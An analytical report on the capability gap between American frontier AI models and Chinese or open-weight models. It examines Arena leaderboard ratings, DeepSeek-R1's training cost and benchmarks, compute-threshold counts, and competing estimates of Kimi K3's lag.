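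There is better evidence that the gap is narrowing in cybersecurity alone. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own tests and estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The two agencies then tested Kimi K3 together, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity and gives no new figure for the general lag.

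## Rating gaps on the Arena leaderboard

Epoch AI and CAISI mostly score models on tasks with right answers. Arena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena, asks visitors which of two answers they prefer. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field, uses Arena's ratings to measure how close competing models are. In 2026 it put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. That percentage depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The underlying gap of 39 rating points means the American model should win about 56% of comparisons between the two.

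### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets two answers, labelled Model A and Model B. Arena chooses the two models. The visitor then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). By 22 November 2026, Arena's main text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

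Arena turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains that each competitor has a strength, and that its chance of beating an opponent is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A model with a strength of 3 should beat a model with a strength of 1 three times out of four. Like Epoch AI's index, the method can compare two models that have never been paired, as long as a chain of other contests connects them.

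Arena reports the strengths on the scale that chess players use for Elo ratings, where 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, as on CAISI's scale. The formula is:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating difference / 400))

| Rating difference | Stronger model's expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 40 points | 56% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

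A tie counts as half a win for each side. Ties of both kinds make up about a quarter of the votes, so a 56% win rate means roughly 44 wins, 32 losses and 24 ties in every 100 comparisons. Arena also publishes ratings that exclude ties, which widens the gaps. In mid-November 2026, the leader was 36 points ahead of the tenth-placed model with ties excluded and 29 points ahead in the standard ratings.

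### The AI Index's gaps

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) concluded that models were converging. The gap between the first and tenth models on the leaderboard had shrunk from 11.9% to 5.4% in about a year, and the gap between the first and second from 4.9% to 0.7%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the American lead over China had "effectively closed" but that closed models had pulled away from open-weight ones again. The win rates in this table follow from the formula:

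| Gap | Date | Points | AI Index's percentage | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open-weight | May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| | January 2024 | not given | 8.0% | |
| | August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| | February 2025 | 23 | 1.7% | 53% |
| | March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| US over China | January 2024 | not given | 9.3% | |
| | February 2025, in the 2025 report | 23 | 1.7% | 53% |
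| | February 2025, in the 2026 report | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| | March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

In the 2025 report, the gap between the best US and Chinese models and the gap between the best closed and open-weight models were both 23 points in February 2025, because both compared the same Google model with the same DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's model was the best Chinese model and also the best open-weight one, so a single release supported two headlines, one about China catching up and one about open models catching up.

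A year later, Stanford HAI put the American lead for that month at five points and named OpenAI's o1 as the leader. The newer report used ratings with "style control", which adjusts for features such as an answer's length and formatting. The older report does not mention this adjustment, which probably explains much of the revision, though Arena also re-estimates old ratings as votes come in.

By late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the second model and 26 more than the tenth. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the top Chinese model and the top open-weight model, had 1,488, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the leaderboard by the Chinese news site IT之家. American models therefore led Chinese ones by 39 points, the same as in March, while closed models' lead over open-weight ones had shrunk from 49 points to 39.

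### Why a percentage of a rating is meaningless

The votes determine only the differences between ratings, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every model without changing any predicted win rate. If two models are rated 1,540 and 1,500, the lead is 40 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating, and the higher-rated model's expected win rate is 56%. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings leaves the lead and the win rate unchanged but lowers the percentage to 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 raises it to 8%.

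This happened on a small scale in 2026, when the American lead was 39 points in both March and November but fell from 2.7% to 2.6%, only because both countries' best ratings had risen. The 2026 report also gives the March gap between closed and open-weight models as 3.3% in its list of highlights and 3.4% in the chapter. The 49-point lead is 3.3% of the leader's rating and 3.4% of the follower's, so Stanford HAI seems to have divided by a different model's rating each time.

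Percentages also make large leads sound small. The 2026 report describes the gap between the United States and China as staying in the single digits over the past year. At ratings like those of March 2026, a 9% gap would be about 131 points, enough for the leader to win 68% of comparisons.

Readers can easily mistake these percentages for differences in exam marks. Scientific American (2025) wrote that the top model had "scored about 12% higher" than the tenth. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap between the United States and China had "collapsed to 2.7%" from 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023, but the 2023 figures were differences in benchmark scores, a different quantity. The gap did narrow. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-4 had more than 1,300 Arena points in May 2023 and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A gap of over 300 points means a win rate of at least 85%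 for the higher-rated model, compared with 56% in March 2026.

A small rating gap can represent a long lag in time. The top rating rose by 24 points between March and November 2026, or about three a month, and at that pace a 39-point rise would take 13 months. Release dates suggest a similar lag. In late November, Kimi K3 ranked 22nd, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released a year earlier, ranked 24th, no more than four points lower.

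### Why ranks are less informative still

A model's rank doesn't show how far its rating is from the next model's or how uncertain those ratings are. When two models are nearly evenly matched, each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven rating points. Gemini 4 Carbon had only 4,255 votes, enough to estimate a win rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, so its rating had a margin of error of about ten points. Its seven-point lead over the second model, Gemini 4 Argon, was therefore too small to show which was better. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many votes. Claude Opus 4.6 had over 84,000 votes and a margin of three points.

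Arena reports this uncertainty as a "rank spread", the best and worst positions a model could hold given all the models' margins of error. In mid-November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 24th, but with just under 4,000 votes its spread ran from 9th to 50th. A model's rank can also change a lot in its first weeks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max entered the leaderboard in fifth place in early August with 1,496 points, according to IT之家. Five weeks later it was 22nd with 1,480.

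A model can also fall in the ranking without getting worse. In the week to 22 November, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to eighth while its rating stayed at 1,503, because Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2 joined the list above it.

Developers that release many models take up many places on the leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records eight additions to its search leaderboard on 13 October 2026, including four from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. The same model can also appear more than once. Claude Opus 4.6 was both 7th and 13th on the text leaderboard in late November, at different settings. The top ten entries on that leaderboard came from only three developers, with six from Anthropic, three from Google and one from Meta.

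A better way to count developers is to keep only each one's best entry and then count those within a stated distance of the leader. These were the ten developers with the highest ratings in mid-November 2026, from Arena, with the AI Index's figures for March where it gives them:

| Developer | Best rating, March 2026 | Best rating, mid-November 2026 | Points behind in November |
|---|---|---|---|
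| Google | 1,494 | 1,526 | 0 |
| Meta | 1,335 | 1,511 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 1,507 | 19 |
| Moonshot | | 1,487 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 1,485 | 41 |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 1,484 | 42 |
| Zhipu | 1,454 | 1,482 | 44 |
| Xiaomi | | 1,480 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 1,475 | 51 |
| xAI | 1,495 | 1,475 | 51 |

Three developers were within 25 points of the leader in November, down from four in March. But eight were within 50 points, up from at least six in March, when ByteDance and Zhipu were 39 and 49 points behind. The top of the leaderboard had become slightly more concentrated, while the group just below it had grown. A forecast about the number of "developers near the top" could therefore be right or wrong depending on the cut-off. Even a developer 50 points behind should win 43% of its comparisons with the leader.

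Meta's rise of 176 points in eight months also shows how quickly a large company can return to the top group. The AI Index had described Meta's performance in March as flat since early 2025.

### Private testing and the Llama 4 episode

The Bradley-Terry method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's contests. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues argued that Arena's practices broke this assumption. Arena let some developers test unreleased models privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, its 2025 family of open-weight models.

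Picking the highest-rated of many variants inflates its rating even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each variant's early rating has a standard error of five points, which corresponds to the usual margin of error of about ten. The highest of 27 such ratings will, on average, be about ten points too high. This excess fades as the chosen model collects new votes after its release. But if Arena's voters really prefer some variants to others, the developer keeps the part of the gain that reflects this preference, whether or not the chosen variant is better at anything else.

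The second complaint was about unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's contests, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. Arena showed closed models to visitors more often than open-weight models and removed fewer of them. Developers can train on prompts and votes from these contests, and in the researchers' experiments such data more than doubled a model's win rate on a test that resembles Arena. If the data helps developers' models in the same way, part of the gap between closed and open-weight models comes from training on questions like Arena's.

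In April 2025, Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with the Arena rating of an "experimental" chat version, which was then in second place. The downloadable version was different, and it ranked 32nd when Arena added it to the leaderboard. Judging by the first result, the gap between open and closed models had nearly disappeared, but nobody outside Meta had the weights of the model that achieved it. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters, and Arena tightened its own rules. Stanford HAI notes that Meta disputed accusations that it had used specialised variants to improve its rankings and trained on test questions.

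Arena also rejected much of the criticism from Singh and colleagues. It disputed some of their figures and said that developers who submitted fewer models were not treated unfairly, because all developers were free to submit more. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism, but it does not address the statistical problem, because the best of 27 attempts and the best of one are different measurements even when the rules allow both. Companies with more money and staff can also make more attempts, which matters for a figure people use to judge whether small developers are keeping up.

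### Leads that voters cannot see

Arena's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, called human satisfaction the "ultimate" measure when they presented the project in *Chatbot Arena*, and the text leaderboard now ranks models on "everyday chat". Votes are a sensible test of this, since people usually know whether an email or a recipe suits them. A near-tie therefore means that most users would lose little by switching to another developer's model, which limits the leader's power over them.

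A large lead on hard problems can produce only a small gap in Arena ratings if most prompts are easy. Suppose that 90% of prompts are so easy that voters choose each model equally often, and that the better model wins 90% of votes on the other 10%. Its overall win rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%, or a lead of 28 rating points. If voters can recognise the better answer on only half of the hard prompts and split evenly on the rest, the win rate falls to 52% and the lead to 14 points. Even a model that won every vote on the hard prompts would lead by only 35 points.

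Existing ratings are consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.6 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 199 points on CAISI's scale but by only 45 points on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, which corresponds to a win rate of 56%. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o, a chat model, also ranked above o3 and the high-effort version of GPT-5 on Arena, although both are reasoning models that OpenAI released later. Both o3 and GPT-5 ranked first on Epoch AI's index when they came out.

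*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. That is too strong for questions whose answers users can check, but when they can't, there is a real risk that they vote for the more persuasive answer. A voter who cannot follow two proofs may choose the one that is written more clearly or confidently, and style control adjusts only for features that Arena can count.

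Arena's other leaderboards help separate the two kinds of question. On WebDev, visitors compare working websites and applications, so they can try the result even if they couldn't have written the code. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 was 19 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the text leaderboard, a win rate of 53%. On WebDev it was 139 points ahead, a win rate of 69%, according to IT之家. The best American model also led the best Chinese one by more on WebDev (70 points) than on text (39 points).

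The gap was even larger on Arena's agent leaderboard, which scores models on longer tasks using signals such as confirmed success and users' praise or complaints. Claude Fable 5.2 led with a net improvement score of 27%, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, was 18th with 7%. The formula for win rates does not apply here because these scores are not ratings. Google led on text, but Anthropic held the top two places on both WebDev and the agent leaderboard. On text, Claude Fable 5.2 was only level with the much older Claude Opus 4.6.

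## DeepSeek-R1 and catching up with little compute

On 24 January 2025, four days after its release, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 shared first place on Arena's style-controlled text leaderboard with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model. DeepSeek had trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. R1 is therefore missing from Epoch AI's list of models above that threshold, which does include models from Inflection and Aramco.

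### What DeepSeek built and what it cost

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, because most of the parameters are in separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, the total would have been 6 × 10^25, far above the threshold.

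*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem repeatedly and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers, and simple rules or test programs checked which were right. During this training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek therefore went back to the base version of V3, trained it on some readable examples, and repeated the process with extra stages.

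V3 took about 2.79 million hours on NVIDIA H800 chips, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The additional training for R1 took 147,000 hours, or $294,000. OODA Loop's *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just $294,000 to train* reports that DeepSeek first disclosed the $294,000 figure in a *Nature* article, well after the release. Even at a full 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second for all 147,000 hours, the chips would have added only 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 was therefore clearly below the 10^25 line.

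Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million, over three times the figure DeepSeek later gave. The estimate assumed that each training step used 65,536 answers, as in some of DeepSeek's earlier work, but the actual number was 512. Epoch AI had identified this assumption as its biggest uncertainty.

Newspapers mostly quoted a cost of "$6 million", which covers only the chip time for V3 and leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of owning the hardware. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware and had access to about 50,000 advanced NVIDIA chips, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. V3's training run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number. The $294,000 figure leaves out even more, including the cost of V3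 itself and of trial runs with a smaller model.

Epoch AI found DeepSeek's reported V3 figures plausible for a model of that design, and if anything a little high. Its spending analysis found that final runs are a minority of research and development compute at other developers too. A fair comparison is between one final run and another, and Patel and colleagues put the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper, at about six million dollars, but an organisation that wanted to repeat its achievement from scratch would have needed hundreds of millions.

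### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek published scores for both models on ten benchmarks, taking o1's from OpenAI's own reports because it was hard to get access to o1 from mainland China:

| Benchmark | What it tests | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 47.0% | 30.1% |
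| DROP | Reading comprehension | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (percentile) | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Bugs in real software | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 96.4% | 97.3% |

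R1 and o1 each scored higher on five of the ten benchmarks compared. Epoch AI reported that o1 won 6 of 11 because DeepSeek's table has two rows for Codeforces. R1 never led by more than 2.5 points, while o1 led by 17 points on SimpleQA and 8 on Aider. R1 had caught up in mathematics and competitive programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, but not in factual knowledge.

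Half of the benchmarks in the table favour o1, so Patel and colleagues were wrong to complain that DeepSeek had left out benchmarks on which R1 did not lead. They objected more convincingly that OpenAI had already shared results for o3, which was much better than R1 or o1 but not yet available to the public.

R1 was also cheaper to use, at $2.20 per million output tokens compared with $60 for o1. Epoch AI thought most of this difference came from OpenAI's profit margin, not from a more efficient model, and Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek was selling at cost.

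Investors around the world sold technology shares, worried that cheap Chinese models would threaten NVIDIA and other leaders, according to OODA Loop. The shares soon recovered, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). The sell-off is poor evidence of a sudden change in the capability gap. DeepSeek had published V3 and its training cost a month earlier, and in December Google had released a reasoning model that was cheaper than R1 and did better on the three benchmarks Google reported.

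### Capable models below the line

R1 was not a one-off. Epoch AI's May 2026 data include several later Chinese models with similar training compute and much higher scores on its capability index:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
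| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 came within four points of GPT-5 with about one-sixteenth of the compute, and Kimi K2.5 beat Grok 4 with about one-eightieth. These ratios are rough, because the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative and could be wrong by a factor of thirty. The comparison with GPT-5 also makes DeepSeek-V3.2 look closer to the frontier than it was, because V3.2 came out nearly four months later. By December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5, seven points above V3.2.

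Still, on these figures, a count of developers with models above 10^25 FLOP would leave out DeepSeek and Moonshot. It would include Zhipu, but only because of two older models that took more compute than GLM-4.7. Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would bring in every model in the table, but also much weaker ones such as Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute as V3 and did far worse on benchmarks.

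### Access and performance

The cost of training a model to a given level falls because better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations required, and better chips reduce the price of each operation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes improvements of 2.8 times a year from algorithms and 1.4 times from chips. Together these cut the cost nearly fourfold a year, which matches the thousandfold fall in five years that CNAS projected. Only the algorithmic improvements help a developer stay below a compute threshold such as 10^25 operations, because better chips don't reduce the number of operations required.

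*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level for the same money, so the biggest spenders can keep reaching new levels first.

Suppose that costs fall fourfold a year, and that a leader spends $160 million on a model each year while a follower spends $10 million. The follower can match the leader's current model in two years, when the cost of training it will have fallen by a factor of 16. That is the access effect. But the leader's $160 million will by then buy a model that would have cost $2.56 billion at the start, and the follower will still be two years behind. If the ratio between the two budgets stays the same, so does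 the lag:

lag in years = ln(budget ratio) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

This formula suggests that falling compute requirements alone do not explain how soon R1 appeared. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times R1's compute. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, a developer with a tenth of the compute should be more than two years behind. Even if they become ten times as efficient each year, the rate Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested, it should be a year behind. R1 arrived about four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview.

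DeepSeek must therefore have gained something that did not benefit OpenAI equally, unless the estimate for o1 is far too high. Its researchers may have been unusually good at saving compute, or they may have benefited from being able to copy OpenAI, which had already shown that reasoning models worked. Several developers followed within months, sometimes with several times less compute. DeepSeek may also have benefited from training on text written by OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues add that reasoning was a new field in which small amounts of compute still brought large gains. They expected followers to take longer to catch up once the leaders learned to spend more on reasoning.

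Most of these advantages are limited. Leaders can also read DeepSeek's papers, and a follower that copies a method the day it is released still needs months to train a new model. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not fully close the gap, although training on the leaders' outputs might reduce it several-fold.

### Whether scale stops paying

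Gundlach and colleagues argue that the richest developers' advantage will eventually fade even if they keep increasing their spending. Their argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. Loss falls as training compute, C, rises, but more and more slowly:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. In their example, a leader and a "meek" developer both start with $1,000. The meek developer spends the same amount on each new model, while the leader spends about 3.6 times as much every year. Both benefit equally from better algorithms and chips. Their numbers give these results:

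| Years since the start | Leader's spending relative to follower's | Gap in loss | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3 | 46 times | 0.20 | 17 months |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 | 29 months |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 58 months |

The gap in loss is largest after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, because both models approach the same floor. But the follower's lag grows by almost six months every year, so the follower can appear to be catching up in scores while it falls further behind in time.

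The timing depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. With an older estimate of the relationship between compute and loss, the gap doesn't start to shrink for about ten years. The evidence Gundlach and colleagues collected was also mixed. Models that were cheap to run had been catching up with the best ones on a widely used benchmark, but the gap seemed steady or growing when the researchers compared models by size, a rough substitute for training compute.

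All three researchers later co-wrote *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), the main reply to their own argument. It shows that the gap always closes on a measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100%. On a measure without one, the gap normally closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A score that rose exactly that fast would gain only a fixed amount each time compute was squared.

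The same ability can often be measured in either way. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Their scores on a test of single steps differ by less than a percentage point. But if a task requires getting 100 steps in a row right, the first model succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%. A user who checks the work after every step would barely notice the difference, while a user who wants to hand over a long project would pay a lot for the better model. Fogelson and colleagues therefore expect some capabilities to spread widely and others to stay with a few wealthy developers.

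Their analysis also applies to Epoch AI's index, which has no maximum. They note that its underlying scale rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. If so, a leader with ten times the follower's effective compute should stay a fixed number of points ahead, and its lead should grow if it increases its spending faster than the follower does. Diminishing returns are therefore no reason to expect the score gap on that index to disappear.

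R1 is a poor test of either view because DeepSeek did not have a small fixed budget, and much of R1's improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than from predicting human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their model applies to systems trained with reinforcement learning, which can learn skills that people do not have.

### A record low and a record high in the same month

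Researchers disagree on how far behind open-weight models were at the time. An analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was larger on private tests than on public ones and had been smallest around R1's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the gap was widest, at 9.8 months, when V3 was released, less than four weeks before R1.

Both can be right, because R1 reasoned at length before answering and V3 did not. The frontier had moved to models that reasoned this way, and R1 passed several score levels that o1-preview had first reached 4.3 months earlier. The lag could therefore fall by more than half between Christmas and late January. The 17-benchmark analysis does not show this drop because it fits a smooth curve to measurements from many months.

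V3's measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* scores old models on an index of difficult tests from 2026, on which V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. Cloutier and colleagues used tests that were popular when V3 came out, such as school mathematics and short programming problems. On their combined scale, V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 95.5, which they counted as a match. Their choice of tests shortens V3's lag by more than two months.

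The same study rated R1 less favorably. R1 started 12.1 points behind on a set of harder reasoning tests, and Cloutier and colleagues considered that gap closed only when DeepSeek released an updated version in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. Later followers caught up faster. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. But by then OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing a new model every 51 days on average, so each had released a newer model by the time a follower caught up with its earlier one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* also shows that the lag has shrunk since V3, to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026, while the 17-benchmark analysis shows that it has grown since R1.

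## Kimi K3 and the spread of answers for one model

Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Estimates of how far it trailed the American frontier range from about five weeks to six months, and most come from one commentator who applied several methods to it. Most of the spread comes from the choice of index, some from the matching rule, and a little from the choice of release date.

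### What Moonshot announced

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Moonshot's K2 models. It has 896 experts, of which 16 process any one token. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi calculates that about 50 billion parameters are active at a time. At six operations per active parameter per token, Moonshot would have needed about 33 trillion tokens of training data, more than twice what DeepSeek used for V3, to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A count based on that threshold could therefore miss K3, the largest open-weight model yet released.

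For its first 11 days, K3 was available only through Moonshot's own service. Moonshot published the weights with a technical report on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

The announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), was more modest than many of the headlines that followed. It conceded that K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", which it named as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gave scores on 35 benchmarks. The table shows how many of them K3 won against each of three American models:

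| Type of benchmark | Number | Beat Claude Opus 4.8 | Beat GPT-5.6 Sol | Beat Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Agentic (multi-step work with tools) | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 30 | 19 | 12 |

These results support the claim that K3 was close to the frontier in coding. They are weaker evidence about general ability, because 24 of the 35 tests cover vision or agentic work. None of the 35 tests covers cybersecurity, biology or very long documents, and they include little hard mathematics.

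Moonshot ran K3 on several coding tests with its own agent software, which could have raised K3's scores. On DeepSWE, the only one of these tests where Moonshot also reported a result with neutral software, the score barely changed (67.5 against 67.3). Some of Fable 5's scores may be too low, because the weaker Opus 4.8 could answer when Fable 5 refused a request.

### The verdict that China had caught up

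K3 debuted in first place on WebDev, Arena's ranking for front-end coding. On the text leaderboard, it ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported both results the day after the launch. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said that K3 "may be the single biggest release of the year", according to Fortune (2026).

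Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, went further in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as saying that the old lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, in third place behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, had scored 44, and the best open-weight model before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, had scored 51. Artificial Analysis described K3 as comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. That comparison could imply a lag of seven or twelve weeks, because Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 seven weeks before K3 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 twelve weeks before it.

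The Arena result was real but narrow, and it didn't last. By late November, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 70 points on Arena's WebDev leaderboard. thezvi criticised Axios for declaring the American lead gone based on Arena alone, and estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, most likely six.

He also expected K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, partly because Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort. But Moonshot's table lists Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 at maximum effort too. Tuning to public benchmarks also cannot fully explain K3's scores, because K3 did well on AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work whose contents Moonshot could not have seen. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it came second to Fable 5 on that test, though it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

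### Lags from five weeks to six months

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) made the most detailed calculations, measuring the backward-looking lag on two indexes with several matching rules. Raschka's comparison of open-weight models, which uses a third index, gives a lag of 95 days.

| Estimate by | Scale | Method | K3 matched to | Lag |
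|---|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Next model above | Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 months |
| scaling01 | Same | Next model below | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Same | Point between those two models | | 1.5 months |
| scaling01 | Same | Distance between trend lines | | 2.9 months |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Next model above | | 95 days (3.1 months) |
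| scaling01 | Preliminary ECI | Next model above | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months |
| scaling01 | Same | Next model below | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Same | Distance between trend lines | | 6.1 months |

The choice of index changes the estimate more here than the matching rule does. On either of scaling01's indexes, matching to the trend lines instead of the next model above adds about 1.7 months. Using Epoch's index instead of the Intelligence Index adds about 3.2 months under either rule.

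The trend-line figures also differ slightly from the others because they describe Chinese models in general rather than K3 itself. To get them, scaling01 fitted one line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones, then measured the time between the lines. On the Intelligence Index, K3 was well above the Chinese line, so its own lag is much shorter than the distance between the lines. As scaling01 points out, only later releases can show whether K3 broke the trend or was an outlier.

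Raschka's figure probably also reflects a different choice of release date for K3. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 95 days before Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July and 84 days before Moonshot announced the model on 16 July. Either date is reasonable, since users could try K3 from 16 July but it became an open-weight model only on 27 July. The 11-day difference is small relative to a six-month lag, but it would add 30% to the shortest estimate in the table.

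### Why two indexes disagree about the same model

Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and the company that publishes the index chooses the weights. K3 was strongest on these kinds of tasks. Epoch's index has no hand-picked weights, and a model's rating on it falls if the model scores poorly on a hard test that other leading models do well on.

K3 had such a weakness on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where Epoch AI's first results for the model put it behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. scaling01 concluded that the Intelligence Index measures everyday usefulness and Epoch's index measures general capability. That is a fair description, so both lags can be right. A company choosing a coding assistant in July 2026 would have found K3 only weeks behind on much of its work, while a mathematician would have found it more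 than half a year behind.

The choice of index also changes the forecast. If the trend lines on the Intelligence Index continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027, but if those on Epoch's index continue, they will never catch up.

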